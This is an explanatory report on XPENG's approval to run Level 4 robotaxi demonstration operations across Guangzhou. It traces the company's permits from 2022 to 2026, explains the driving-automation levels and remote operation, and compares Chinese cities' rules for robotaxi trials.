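# XPENG's approval for citywide Level 4 robotaxi demonstration operations in Guangzhou

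## What XPENG announced and the steps that led to it

On 26 October 2026, the Chinese electric-car maker XPENG announced that Guangzhou had approved it to run Level 4 robotaxi demonstration operations throughout the city. A robotaxi is a taxi driven by an automated system. At Level 4, the system drives by itself within stated limits and can bring the car to safety without a human taking over. A demonstration operation is a trial of a transport service under a local permit. XPENG's earlier permits for its robotaxi covered testing, while the new one allows it to try out a full taxi service, from taking the order to dropping off the passenger.

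Little changed for passengers that day, as XPENG kept its robotaxi service, XPENG YOYO, open only to people with an invitation code. According to 凤凰网科技's *小鹏Robotaxi获批L4级示范运营资质，初期凭邀请码体验* (2026), an article by the technology desk of the Chinese news site ifeng, the head of XPENG's robotaxi business said the company would continue to admit riders gradually by code and expand the service area as safety allowed. XPENG was then running trials only in parts of Guangzhou, although the approval was citywide.

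XPENG was founded in 2014 and is based in Guangzhou, with factories there and in Zhaoqing, in the same province. Its shares trade in New York and Hong Kong. It mainly sells cars to private buyers, and it delivered 103,295 cars in the second quarter of 2026, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG Robotaxi completes over 2,000 internal tests in Guangzhou* (2026). The robotaxi is a version of the GX, the company's flagship SUV, with self-driving equipment fitted on the production line. It drives using cameras, without lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). Passengers get privacy glass, reclining seats and a screen in the back, and can set the cabin temperature from the booking app before the car arrives.

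### Where the news of the approval comes from

Almost everything the public knows about the approval comes from XPENG. 凤凰网科技 attributes the news to the company, and its reporter noted that XPENG's material gave neither the fares nor the fleet size. 闫's longer account on the business site Caijing, *小鹏Robotaxi获批L4级示范运营资质 物理AI商业化再进一步* (2026), carries a disclaimer that the site publishes company publicity and that readers should check the content themselves. Even Guangzhou Daily, the newspaper of the city's Communist Party committee, cites no official. Its article, reproduced in 东方财富网's *小鹏Robotaxi获批广州全域L4级示范运营资格* (2026), opens by saying that its reporter "learned" of the approval.

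The three articles also closely resemble one another. Each reports that XPENG will use the trial to work on order response, dispatch, pick-up and the handling of mishaps, and to gain experience with vehicle utilisation, dispatch efficiency, service costs and fleet management. The most likely explanation is that all three draw on a single press release, in which case they amount to one source.

XPENG very probably holds the permission. A company listed on two exchanges would run a large risk by inventing one, and the city's party newspaper repeated the claim. None of the reporters names the body that issued the permission, the number of cars it covers, how long it lasts or what conditions apply. XPENG gave no date of issue, saying only that it had obtained the qualification "recently". No notice from the Guangzhou authorities with these details had been found by early December 2026, though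 one may exist.

Three municipal bureaus approved XPENG's first permit in Guangzhou, which cleared an earlier model for road tests in 2022, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. They were the bureaus for industry and information technology, public security, and transport. The same three may well have given the 2026 approval, but no report confirms it.

### The G9 and the robotaxi plan, 2022 to 2025

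That earlier model was the G9, also an SUV, and its permit came on 31 October 2022, almost exactly four years before the YOYO announcement. According to CnEVPost, a news site on Chinese electric cars, XPENG made much of the permit because robotaxi test cars in China were mostly existing models that developers had rebuilt, usually with a visible rack of sensors on the roof. XPENG had changed only the G9's software, so the test car had the same sensors and computers as the one customers had begun to receive a few days before. Wu Xinzhou, then the vice president in charge of XPENG's autonomous driving centre, argued that starting from a mass-produced car would bring economies of scale, an argument XPENG still makes for the GX.

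XPENG received a second G9 permit in the spring of 2023, this time for tests with passengers. *XPeng G9 greenlighted for passenger-carrying ICV road test in Guangzhou* (Gabriella, 2023) reported on 4 May that the permit covered all of the city's general testing roads. In its own release, XPENG (2023) promised a robotaxi passenger-testing service for all users in Huangpu, a district of Guangzhou, in the second half of 2023. Riders would hail the car through a mini-program, a small app inside the messaging app WeChat. (The release is dated 12 May 2022, evidently by mistake, since it looks back on events of November 2022.) XPENG had therefore announced plans for public rides booked by mini-program more than three years before YOYO. It did not mention the Huangpu service when it presented the GX robotaxi in 2026.

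The present programme began on 5 November 2025, when XPENG said it would launch three mass-produced robotaxi models in 2026 and start pilot operations the same year (Ian, 2025, *Xpeng plans 2026 rollout of three L4 robotaxis using pure-vision ADAS*). He Xiaopeng, the company's chairman and chief executive, added that XPENG was aiming for deployment at scale rather than limited demonstration operations. The permission of October 2026 is an intermediate step towards that goal, since it allows only a demonstration operation. The three models have also been slow to appear, and the 2026 reports describe only one in use, the GX.

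XPENG also confirmed on 16 December 2025 that it had a Level 3 road-test licence in Guangzhou, which Monika (2025) described as covering designated highways and expressways. At Level 3, a person must still take over when the system prompts them. The licence is unrelated to the robotaxi permits, although it came from the same city only weeks before the first of them.

### From road tests to staff rides, January to August 2026

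XPENG obtained the road-test permit for the new robotaxi in January 2026, after the car passed a third-party test on a closed course. Many accounts date the permit to March because XPENG announced it on 2 March, at an event where He Xiaopeng predicted "full autonomous driving" within one to three years. Caixin's *XPeng Wins Permit for Robotaxi Tests* (2026) is one report of the announcement. Internet Info Agency (2026) had already mentioned the permit on 26 February, in an item about an XPENG director's video of the GX driving around a campus with nobody behind the wheel.

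The January date comes from a release that XPENG (2026) issued on 18 May, the day it presented the first production car in Guangzhou. In the same release, the company said it had set up a robotaxi business unit in March to define and test the product and run the service. It also set targets of pilot operations in the second half of 2026 and operation without a safety operator in the car by early 2027. A safety operator is a trained person on board who watches the system and can intervene. The October approval fell within the period set for pilot operations. He later gave the second target as 2027 rather than early 2027.

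Staff trials started in July. By then, an employee could order a car online, have it drive to the pick-up point and ride in it to the destination. He Xiaopeng took the first ride himself. XPENG charged one yuan for some of these trials, mainly to check the payment system and the service process, according to 新浪汽车's *小鹏Robotaxi正式公布品牌名“小鹏悠游” 下单小程序同步上线* (2026). Such a low fare doesn't show what riders would pay for the trip, and XPENG gave no fare for the demonstration operation.

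In late August XPENG gained permission to test with nobody in the driver's seat, though staff may still sit elsewhere in the car or supervise it remotely. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported XPENG's announcement on 27 August. Guangzhou sorts its test roads into classes, and the permission applied to designated roads of classes one, two and three. The permission was for road tests, so for the time being someone still sat in the driver's seat whenever the car carried passengers.

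### How many rides

XPENG has published one measure of the service's activity, the number of trial orders completed, and has done so three times. On an earnings call on 24 August, He said that the production robotaxi had completed more than 2,000 internal test orders in Guangzhou. *没有司机的出租车登场！小鹏Robotaxi定名“悠游”打车小程序已上线* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 快科技, put the figure at more than 2,200 by 8 October. At the approval in late October, it was "more than 2,000" again in both Gasgoo's *XPENG YOYO Secures L4 Autonomous Driving Demo Permit* (2026) and 郑's *小鹏获批广州全域L4级Robotaxi示范运营资质* (2026), and 郑 presented it as the total to date.

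A running total can't fall, so the October figure is presumably the August one used again. The first two figures are harder to reconcile with a growing service. If the trials began on 1 July, 2,000 orders by 24 August means an average of at least 36 a day. Another 200 or so by 8 October would mean only four or five a day. The trials may have slowed down after the summer, or "more than 2,000" may have been well out of date when He used it, or well below the true number. Every one of these figures is a minimum, so the daily rates are only rough estimates.

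No outside body has confirmed the counts. They don't cover distance, hours, or how often a person had to step in, and most of the riders were XPENG's own employees, who are likely to be more forgiving than the public. A few thousand short trips are enough to show that the service works from order to drop-off, but very few for judging its safety.

### The name, the app and the codes

XPENG named the service on 8 October. The Chinese name is 小鹏悠游, in which the third character suggests leisure and the fourth suggests an outing. XPENG chose the English name, XPENG YOYO, to be short and easy to read abroad. On the same day, the company opened a robotaxi page on its website and put a booking mini-program online. TechNode's *XPENG names robotaxi service YOYO and opens invitation-based registration in China* (2026) accurately described this as opening registration to users in China, but, as 快科技 pointed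 out, users needed a code to hail a ride, and the cars ran only within a designated part of Guangzhou.

The codes let XPENG control demand. It can decide how many people use the service at once and admit outsiders as it adds cars or streets. But the codes also let XPENG choose who gets to report on the service, which makes it harder to judge from outside. It is unknown how many codes XPENG had issued by the time of the approval, or what share went to people with no tie to the company.

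XPENG's own wording adds to the confusion over dates. On 8 October, when it presented a brand and an app, it said the robotaxi business was moving from technical validation to operation open to users and the search for a business model. On 26 October it described nearly the same transition, from technical validation to validating operations and a business model. Only the second announcement was based on a new permission.

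With the permission, XPENG could plan for more than single trips. *XPENG receives approval for citywide L4 Robotaxi demonstration operations in Guangzhou* (Monika, 2026) lists what the company planned to adjust over time, including pick-up and drop-off points and how the service connects districts.

### From the approval to the promised opening

On 25 November XPENG announced that passengers had begun riding in its robotaxis with the driver's seat empty (IT之家, *小鹏Robotaxi开启主驾无人载客体验，已获批L4级示范运营资质*, 2026). *小鹏发布首款Robotaxi定制车型YOYO-01，计划2027年推出* (杨, 2026) reports that, at its technology day that afternoon, XPENG said it planned to start demonstration operations with the driver's seat empty in some areas by the end of 2026. The company also unveiled the YOYO-01, a purpose-built robotaxi that it intends to launch in 2027, according to the same report.

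The company also began to advertise its speed, saying it took eight months to go from road tests with a person in the driver's seat to road tests without one, and eleven months to go from launching the business to getting the demonstration permit. Both figures roughly match the dates above, but they depend on the starting date chosen. XPENG counts the eleven months from November 2025, which leaves out the G9 and the three years before.

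In the latest step, He Xiaopeng announced on 5 December, at a party in Guangzhou for the company's twelfth anniversary, that the service would open to the public that month. Robotaxis had brought long-serving employees and their families to the party. IT之家's *小鹏悠游Robotaxi本月正式对公众开放* (2026) reported the announcement the next day but gave no opening date, fare or service area. XPENG did not explain whether "open to the public" means ending the invitation codes or issuing many more of them. No report up to 6 December describes the service as open, and a ride in a YOYO still requires a code.

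## Level 4 and the person in the driver's seat

XPENG's approval is for Level 4 driving. The level determines which duties the car handles and which a human handles, but not whether a staff member rides along. XPENG has described its robotaxi as Level 4 since November 2025, but a person sat at the wheel during the car's first months on public roads.

The international reference for levels of driving automation is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), often cited as J3016. SAE, an association of engineers, wrote it with the International Organization for Standardization. China's national standard is the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Taxonomy of Driving Automation for Vehicles* (2021), or GB/T 40429-2021, in force since March 2022. Both define levels from 0, no automation, to 5, a car that can drive itself wherever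 a human could. Their definitions of Levels 2, 3 and 4 closely match.

### Who does what at Levels 2, 3 and 4

Both standards define the work of driving to include steering, accelerating, braking, watching the road and reacting to what happens there, but not choosing the destination. The level depends on how the system and the human share this work, and on who acts when the system can't continue.

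| | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers, accelerates and brakes | System | System | System |
| Watches the road and reacts | Driver, with partial help from the system | System | System |
| Acts when the system fails or reaches its limits | Driver | Standby driver, usually after an alert | System |
| Role of a person in the driver's seat | Driver who supervises all the time | Standby driver who may look away | Passenger |

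At Level 2, the system can steer and control speed at the same time, but it recognises only some of what can happen on a road. The driver therefore has to watch constantly and correct any mistake immediately. The driver assistance in XPENG's private cars works at this level.

At Level 3, the person in the driver's seat may stop watching the road but has to stay ready to take over. When the system meets a problem it can't handle, it alerts that person, and under J3016 it must keep driving for at least several seconds after the alert. The person must also react to an obvious fault such as a burst tyre, even without an alert.

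That duty disappears at Level 4. The car may offer the controls to someone in the driver's seat, but if nobody takes them, it must always bring itself to a safe stop. A system that can pull over by itself only where there is an empty hard shoulder is still Level 3.

XPENG also has a licence to test at Level 3, which it confirmed in December 2025. According to Gasgoo's *XPENG secures L3 road test license in Guangzhou* (2025), XPENG was the third carmaker in China with such a licence, after Changan and BYD. The licence doesn't let XPENG sell Level 3 cars, for which the industry ministry had just issued its first approvals.

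The road-test permit for the Level 4 robotaxi followed about a month later, so XPENG does not appear to have needed to complete Level 3 first. SAE International uses the level numbers to describe how driving is divided between a person and the system, and does not rank the levels by quality or by the order in which they are introduced.

### Limits and safe stops

A Level 4 system has to do all this only within its operational design domain, the conditions its makers designed it for. These can include road type, speed, area, weather, light and time of day. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that drives only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. The Chinese standard adds a broader term, operational design condition, which also covers the state of the vehicle and the people inside. A Level 4 system must not start outside its conditions, and it must detect when it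 is about to leave them.

How hard Level 4 is to achieve depends largely on the domain. Airport shuttles on closed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, and SAE considers it harder to engineer a Level 3 car for mixed traffic and bad weather. Under both standards, an accurate description of a system must therefore state its domain as well as its level. In October, XPENG named the level and the city but did not specify speeds, weather or hours. The city's permission doesn't supply those details because it covers where XPENG may operate, not the conditions the car can handle.

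Press reports can blur the meaning of Level 4. Internet Info Agency (2026), reporting on the robotaxi's road-test permit, wrote that the car could operate without human intervention "in most environments". Level 4 is a narrower and stricter standard. The car should never need a human to rescue it within its domain, and it should drive outside that domain only for as long as it takes to stop safely.

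Such a stop aims to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. Depending on the fault and the road, the car might pull onto the shoulder, switch on its hazard lights and call for help. It might also return to its depot or stop in its lane. "Minimal" means the least risk available in the circumstances, because a car stopped in a lane of moving traffic is still in some danger. In rare cases, such as a complete loss of power, the automated system can't do even this, and a simpler mechanism may have to brake the car to a stop wherever it is.

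### A broken-down lorry in heavy rain

Suppose that a car is driving along a main road in a downpour and a broken-down lorry blocks its lane.

In a Level 2 car, the driver is responsible for dealing with the lorry from the start. The system may brake for it, but may fail to recognise a stationary vehicle through the spray. The driver has to see the lorry, make sure the car slows down in time, and steer round it when the next lane is clear. The driver must also judge whether the road is too wet to use the system at all.

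In a Level 3 car, the driver may be looking at something else. If the rain is within the design limits, the system has to spot the lorry and slow down by itself. It may then be able to change lanes. If it can't, it alerts the driver, who must take the wheel and find a way round. The alert could also come before the lorry is in view, if the rain has hidden the lane markings for too long. Either way, the system has to keep the car under control while the driver gets ready. If the driver has fallen asleep, some cars will stop in their lane, but Level 3 doesn't require this.

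In a Level 4 car, the only person on board can be asleep in the back. If a lorry is in the way, the system has to detect it, slow down and either pass it or stop. If rain exceeds the system's design limits, or water obscures a camera it needs, the car has to reach a minimal risk condition without help from anyone inside. A car that waits behind the lorry with its hazard lights on meets the Level 4 requirements, even if the passenger doesn't reach their destination and could fairly complain about the service.

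### Who decides that a car is Level 4

The manufacturer decides a system's level. SAE International says levels are "assigned, rather than measured", because no set of tests could establish a system's level conclusively. The level is based on what the designers intend the system to do and what they expect of its users. Poor performance by the system or the user doesn't change the level. For example, a Level 3 driver who falls asleep is still responsible for taking over.

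A car can therefore be Level 4 with a safety operator at the wheel. During tests, the operator watches the road and corrects mistakes, much as a Level 2 driver would. But SAE considers it wrong to call the test car Level 2, because the operator is there only for testing and isn't part of the intended design. That is sensible, since otherwise the same software would change level whenever someone sat behind the wheel. It also means that a Level 4 prototype might need its operator to grab the wheel every kilometre or might drive for months without help. The "Level 4" in XPENG's approval is therefore not evidence of how well the car drives, which has to be judged from figures on crashes and interventions.

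China is adding safety requirements that go beyond a car's level of automation. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide compiled with the help of language models, lists the country's first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, which was issued in July 2026 and takes effect in July 2027. It will require these systems to be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver, and inspectors will check the manufacturer's safety file and run confirmation tests. Manufacturers still assign the level, but according to the guide, an opinion that the Supreme People's Court issued in September 2026 provides for remedies when a company makes misleading claims about it.

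### One model for Levels 2 to 4

On 27 August 2026, XPENG announced that a single technical base now served every level from 2 to 4. According to 新浪汽车's *已实现L2至L4能力贯通！小鹏官宣进入主驾无人关键道路验证* (2026), the full model drives the robotaxi. XPENG also uses it to train smaller versions, a method called distillation, for Level 2 assistance in private cars, because these cars have less computing power. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that one of the smaller versions, Turing VLA 2.0 Lite, improves as the base model does.

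The standards allow for such a family of models because a level applies to the function in use at a given moment, not to the car or the neural network. SAE describes a single vehicle that offers Level 1 cruise control, Level 2 assistance on highways, Level 3 driving in traffic jams and Level 4 valet parking, using much the same hardware and software.

Someone who buys a private XPENG car whose software descends from the robotaxi's still has to watch the road, because at Level 2 the driver is the fallback. A long record of Level 2 driving also doesn't prove that the robotaxi is ready. In a Level 2 car, an attentive human corrects the system's errors before they cause harm, and a Level 4 car may have to handle those same errors without a driver.

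### What a remote operator can do

People often call any car with an empty driver's seat "driverless", whether a human is supervising it or driving it remotely. In early tests, a safety operator usually sits behind the wheel with all the controls in reach. The company can later move that person to another seat, perhaps with a button to stop the car, or send the car out with no staff on board and have someone supervise it over a data link. A human can also drive the car remotely, steering and braking it from a distance.

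The Chinese terms in XPENG's announcements are more exact than the English. 主驾无人 means nobody is in the driver's seat, and 无安全员 means there is no safety operator. A car with a safety operator in the front passenger seat fits the first description but not the second.

SAE International separates remote assistance from remote driving. Assistance means giving the car information or advice when it meets a situation it can't manage. In one of SAE's examples, a Level 4 car stops for an object in its lane. A remote operator sees through the car's cameras that the object is an empty bag and instructs the car to go on. At unexpected roadworks, the operator can give the car a new path to follow. The same help would get a robotaxi past the lorry. The car remains Level 4 because it still does the steering and braking itself, and it has to react if a cyclist appears on the new path.

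Remote driving doesn't count as automation under J3016. The operator steers and brakes in real time, and depends on the data link to see. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car covers about 14 metres per second, so a half-second delay in the operator's braking adds about seven metres to the stopping distance. Remote driving is easier to justify for moving a stranded car slowly out of the way. SAE gives the example of a remote driver returning a delivery vehicle to its yard after it has parked itself because of a fault.

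The two forms of help differ most when the connection drops. A Level 4 car that was only receiving advice can carry on by itself, or stay where it is if it was waiting for an answer. If a person was driving it remotely, the automated system has to take control at once and bring the car to a minimal risk condition. A Level 4 car can benefit from the connection, but it must be able to stop safely without it. SAE classes a system that sometimes needs a remote person to deal with its failures as Level 3, even if nobody is in the car, but adds that this alone wouldn't make the system unsafe.

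Some Chinese cities have begun to regulate remote supervision. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* summarises rules that Shanghai brought into force on 30 October 2026. If a driverless test car becomes stuck, it must carry out a minimal-risk response, and the company must send someone to it within 15 minutes. Each remote safety operator looks after one car by default, or up to three if the authorities agree. Jiangmen, also in Guangdong province, sets a maximum of three cars per operator too. An operator can't drive three cars at once, so this works only if the cars rarely need help and seldom need it at the same time. Neither city's rules apply to XPENG in Guangzhou, but they show what remote supervision involves.

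He Xiaopeng disclosed in August that XPENG had finished developing what it calls a cloud takeover platform. In the Chinese standard, "taking over" means a person obtains control of the car from the system. If XPENG uses the word in that sense, its remote staff can drive the car as well as send it guidance. That would be compatible with Level 4 as long as the car can also reach safety without them. XPENG's announcements don't cover the speeds at which staff may take over, the delay on the remote connection, or how the car responds when the connection fails.

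### How far XPENG has moved its staff out of the car

The August permission was for "remote testing" of intelligent connected vehicles, the Chinese term for cars with automated driving and data links. It newly allowed the driver's seat to be empty, with staff monitoring the car through the cloud platform and taking over if necessary. The robotaxi had held a permit for public roads since January, although 新浪汽车 presented the August permission as a move from closed testing to real traffic.

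XPENG didn't say which streets the August permission covered, how many cars each remote operator would watch, or whether another member of staff would sit in the car. The permission is limited to roads of classes one to three. XPENG gained a separate approval for the whole city in October, but it has announced no extension of the August permission.

The November rides with the driver's seat empty were tests, although they took place a month after the approval for demonstration operations. According to 新浪网's *何小鹏回应Robotaxi主驾无人载客* (2026), He Xiaopeng called them tests at the technology day and described demonstration operations with no one in that seat as a later step. XPENG was still using the word "tests" in early December.

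It is unclear whether anyone from XPENG sat elsewhere in the car. 新浪财经's *主驾连安全员都没有，小鹏Robotaxi坐起来真的安全吗？* (2026) is the only account found that mentions this, and it puts a safety operator in the front passenger seat. However, it names no source, and a note at the end discloses that AI generated the text from public information. The account may well be right, because IT之家 repeated on the same day XPENG's aim of carrying passengers without a safety operator in 2027, which suggests that one was still involved. But that operator could also have been at a desk rather than in the car.

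XPENG's two targets for removing the operator don't conflict, because one concerns the person in the driver's seat and the other concerns any operator in the car. The November plan, for the end of 2026, covers only the driver's seat, so XPENG could fulfil it with a safety operator in the passenger seat. The May target, for early 2027, requires that no operator be on board, according to the trade site Future Transport News.

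He Xiaopeng's August version omits the words "on board", so taken literally it would rule out remote operators too. But he also mentioned the takeover platform, so he presumably meant that the car would carry no staff and people would still supervise it remotely. If so, the goal is the same as in May but the deadline is looser, since "2027" could mean as late as December.

### Whether the October approval requires a safety operator

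XPENG hasn't said whether the robotaxis will have a safety operator in the driver's seat. The company text that 闫 published on the day of the announcement covers dispatch, pick-up points and business partners but doesn't mention a safety operator. 凤凰网科技 didn't mention one either. The permission presumably specifies this, but its text hasn't come to light.

XPENG's later actions suggest that the approval didn't by itself put cars with empty driver's seats into service. The company treats demonstration operations with no one in the driver's seat as a further step, and plans them only for some areas, although the approval covers the whole city. If Guangzhou had already allowed them everywhere, XPENG would have had strong reason to announce that in October, because it would have been much bigger news. Demonstration operations most likely start with a safety operator behind the wheel.

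It is harder to tell who imposes that limit. Guangzhou may require an operator until XPENG qualifies for a further permission. Shenzhen's Pingshan district, for example, sets rising thresholds for testing and demonstration, and its rules specifically cover cars with an empty driver's seat. Or Guangzhou may have left the decision to XPENG, which may be keeping staff at the wheel out of caution.

He Xiaopeng promised to open the service to the public in December but didn't say who would be in the car, so this remains unresolved. If XPENG keeps to both plans, whether a passenger finds someone in the driver's seat at the end of the month could depend on the part of Guangzhou.

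## Demonstration operation: the permission and its conditions

Many Chinese cities have a stage called demonstration operation (示范运营), but the national rules on automated driving don't define it. Its conditions therefore vary from city to city, and Guangzhou sets those that apply to XPENG.

### The stages of permission

The ministries for industry, public security and transport issued the national trial rules on road testing and demonstration application in 2021, and cities then wrote their own versions. *深圳市智能网联汽车道路测试与示范应用管理实施细则（修订征求意见稿）*, a draft by Shenzhen's transport bureau (深圳市交通运输局) based on the national rules, defines a test site as an area with a physical boundary and the roads and equipment that tests need. It defines road testing as trying out automated driving on designated stretches of road that ordinary traffic also uses, and demonstration application (示范应用) as carrying people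 or goods on such stretches on a trial basis.

Other cities, including Shantou in the same province as Guangzhou, use nearly the same words, presumably because they all copied the national text. 汕头市人民政府's *汕头市智能网联汽车道路测试与示范应用管理实施细则（试行）（征求意见稿）* also cites provincial measures of 2022, whose title likewise mentions only road testing and demonstration application.

The later stages are local additions and vary by city. 厦门市工信局's *厦门市智能网联汽车道路测试、示范应用、示范运营实施细则（2026年版）（征求意见稿）* (2026), a draft from Xiamen, adds demonstration operation. In Nanjing, *南京市智能网联汽车道路测试、示范应用与商业化试点管理实施细则（试行）（征求意见稿）* adds a commercial pilot, a trial of paid passenger or goods transport. Commercial operation comes after that, with cars that have passed their tests and meet the industry's requirements running as a business. Xinjiang and Chongqing included demonstration operation in new rules in September 2026, according to *Chinese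 Automated Driving Standards*.

| Stage | What the company does | Origin of the term | XPENG's GX robotaxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-course test | Tests the car on a site without other traffic | National rules | Passed by January 2026 |
| Road test | Tests automated driving on designated public roads | National rules | Since January 2026 |
| Demonstration application | Carries people or goods on a trial basis | National rules | No separate permit announced |
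| Demonstration operation | Runs a transport service on a trial basis | Local rules | Approval announced in October 2026 |
| Commercial operation | Runs a regular transport business | Local rules | Not reached |

XPENG may not have needed a separate permit for demonstration application. Guangzhou has had its own category of road tests with passengers since at least 2020, and its 2021 scheme combined the two demonstration stages under one name, 应用示范运营 ("application demonstration operation").

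### What "operation" adds

The Xiamen draft's definitions of demonstration application and demonstration operation differ by one expression, 运营类, roughly "of a commercial transport kind". The draft puts the city's transport bureau in charge of demonstration operation, while the industry bureau coordinates the daily work.

A draft of Shanghai's *上海市智能网联汽车测试与示范实施办法* (2021) explains the difference more fully. In demonstration application, the cars simulate carrying passengers or goods. In demonstration operation, they carry actual passengers or goods on specified routes as a "quasi-commercial" activity, and the company must hold a transport operating licence or work with a company that has one. 上海市经济和信息化委员会 issued the final measures in October 2021, and new ones replaced them five years later.

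Wuxi, a city near Shanghai, describes demonstration operation as a commercial trial run. Under *无锡市智能网联汽车道路测试与示范应用管理实施细则*, companies must go through the stages in order. Each stage has a form with a driver and a driverless form, which includes remote driving.

In all three cities, a company in demonstration operation is running a transport business on trial. It doesn't have to accept every customer, and its cars may run with or without someone behind the wheel. Guangzhou may well separate the stage of operation from the question of whether the car needs a driver, as Wuxi does. That would explain why XPENG still treats demonstration operation with an empty driver's seat as a later step.

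### Guangzhou's road-test rules

The most detailed conditions Guangzhou is known to have published are the road-test rules in the city government's gazette (广州市人民政府, 2020). They took effect in January 2020 for three years, so they have lapsed. But they were in force when XPENG received its first G9 permit, and some of their vocabulary reappears in the company's 2026 permissions.

The city's bureaus for transport, industry and public security shared responsibility, and the transport bureau handled the daily work. An outside body appointed by the bureaus first checked the applicant's papers and arranged a test on a closed course, unless the company already had a permit from another city or country. A committee of experts then reviewed the application, and the three bureaus decided. A successful company could test for up to six months before applying for an extension. It could start with at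 most ten cars, on temporary plates.

The company had to show that it could monitor its cars remotely in real time and reconstruct any incident. It needed liability insurance of at least 5 million yuan per car, or a guarantee for the same amount. Test drivers needed at least three years' experience and a clean record on drink-driving and serious crashes.

Companies gained access to harder roads by driving more test kilometres. The traffic police graded test roads from class one, the easiest, to class three, according to traffic and speed limits. A newcomer could use only class one. It could move to class two after 5,000 kilometres, or after 3,000 if its cars had averaged more than 20 kilometres between human takeovers over the previous three months. Class three required 30,000 kilometres, or 20,000 with an average of more than 40 kilometres between takeovers. A company that had caused a crash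 or lost control of a car could not move up.

These thresholds were low for a robotaxi. A taxi that covers 200 kilometres a day and needs help every 40 kilometres would need it five times a day. A company that qualified by the longer route didn't have to meet any takeover figure. Access to class-three roads therefore showed that a company had experience, but not that its cars could operate without a driver.

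The rules on remote testing were stricter. A company needed 30,000 kilometres of tests before it could apply, and could start with five cars. Each car needed its own remote driver and a vehicle following it, and could not exceed 30 kilometres per hour. Remote tests could take place only on class-one and class-two roads, and never in the same car as a passenger test.

XPENG's August permission for remote testing extended to class-three roads, and in November passengers rode with the driver's seat empty. Guangzhou has evidently relaxed the limit on roads and probably the ban on passengers. XPENG hasn't disclosed whether the city still requires a following vehicle or low speeds.

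Under the 2020 rules, "remote testing" also included tests in which the person at the remote controls sat inside the car. If Guangzhou still uses the term this way, the August permission doesn't establish whether XPENG's robotaxi runs without staff on board.

### The 2021 scheme and the 2025 Regulation

On 14 July 2021, Guangzhou released two policy papers on automated vehicles in mixed traffic (roads shared with human drivers). The scheme would start in Nansha and Huangpu districts. It would extend to the entire city "when conditions are ripe", according to *Guangzhou OKs automatic driving in pilot zones* (Zheng, 2021), which cited the city's party newspaper.

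The city planned five phases by 2025. According to Guangzhou Development District's *Huangpu to pilot mixed driving environment* (2021), the phases differed in the types of vehicle, the proportion of automated vehicles and how closely the cars worked with roadside equipment. The city would support taxis, ride-hailing cars, buses and trucks first, and explore parcel delivery, post and street cleaning later. Gabriella's *Guangzhou greenlights autonomous vehicles for pilot operation* reported four stages for Nansha, with at most 2,000 vehicles by 2025. Nansha may have divided the same period differently.

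Before each new phase, the scheme required 180 days without accidents and a review by the city. Yicai Global, a financial news service, reported that the 180-day condition applied to the vehicles in general, whereas Guangzhou Development District said it applied to "a large proportion" of them. Under the stricter version, a single accident in a large fleet could delay every company in the scheme.

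Companies had to meet much stricter requirements than for road tests. Yicai Global reported that an applicant had to be registered in Guangzhou, have paid-in capital of at least 100 million yuan, and have tested for at least 24 months over at least a million kilometres. To cover a million kilometres in two years, each car in a fleet of ten would have to drive about 137 kilometres every day. At least a fifth of the distance had to come from what Yicai calls the "third phase", without a crash or loss of control. This probably refers to class-three roads, since a company could hardly have driven in a later phase of a scheme it was still applying to join.

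XPENG's current robotaxi has had a road-test permit only since January 2026, so it could not have met the 24-month condition. The city may have counted the earlier tests with the G9, or since changed the conditions. A change in the conditions is more likely, because the scheme's timetable ended in 2025 and the city had by then adopted a new local law.

The Regulation on the Innovative Development of Intelligent Connected Vehicles (广州市智能网联汽车创新发展条例) took effect on 28 February 2025. According to *Pony.ai launches robotaxi routes in Guangzhou* (Qiu, 2025), it commits the city to promoting pilot areas for mixed traffic, with a focus on connecting routes. Describing the August 2024 draft, the Guangzhou Municipal Government reported that the city would support automated driving in taxis and at transport hubs such as airports, and would gradually open more roads to mixed traffic.

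*Guangzhou drafts rules for self-driving* (2024) reports that the draft also required companies to keep their vehicles safe in operation, investigate accidents promptly and store complete, continuous operating data for use in establishing liability. The city's legislators may have changed these provisions before adopting the Regulation.

The Regulation is the most likely legal basis for XPENG's permission, though the reports of the approval don't confirm it.

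Other cities' requirements suggest what XPENG may have had to submit. Nanjing's checklist for demonstration application, 南京市工业和信息化局's *智能网联汽车示范应用申请材料清单*, includes a full record of the car's road tests on the roads where the company wants to carry passengers. The company must also prove that the cars match those it tested, and supply a plan analysing the risks and how the company will deal with them.

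Shantou lets several companies apply together for either demonstration stage. According to 汕头市人民政府's *道路测试与示范主体、驾驶人及车辆相关要求*, at least one of them must be able to run the service, and they must agree in writing on how to divide liability. A joint application would suit a carmaker with no experience of running taxis.

### Fares and two borderline rides

Guangzhou's 2020 rules let companies recruit adult volunteers through an app for passenger tests, but companies had to insure them and could not charge them or use the test cars for any transport business. The 2021 scheme was more permissive, as Gabriella described its robotaxi service in Nansha as a commercial pilot. Jiangmen now allows companies with enough testing and demonstration experience to run paid pilots if they publish their charges, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*.

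XPENG's permission for demonstration operation probably also allows it to charge fares, since a company can't learn much about the economics of a taxi service without them. But the city may have attached conditions, such as separate approval of its prices, and XPENG hasn't confirmed that it is allowed to charge.

Payment alone is a poor guide to which stage a robotaxi service has reached. XPENG's one-yuan rides for staff began in the summer of 2026, when the company had announced only permission for road tests. Under Nanjing's definition, these rides could count as part of a commercial pilot because the passengers paid. Under Shanghai's 2021 definition, they would be a simulation because XPENG was carrying its own employees to check its payment system. Shanghai's definition is more sensible here, as XPENG wasn't yet offering the rides to outside customers.

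Guangzhou's 2020 rules banned charging anyone who took part in a test, but they had lapsed more than three years earlier, and a later rule might well allow a token internal payment. The yuan payment is therefore not evidence that XPENG already had the right to charge or that it broke a rule.

An outsider's ride with an invitation code is different because the company is serving a customer, even one it chose. Such a ride can count as demonstration operation under the Xiamen, Shanghai and Wuxi definitions, which don't require a service to be open to everyone. The Xiamen and Shanghai definitions don't mention a fare either.

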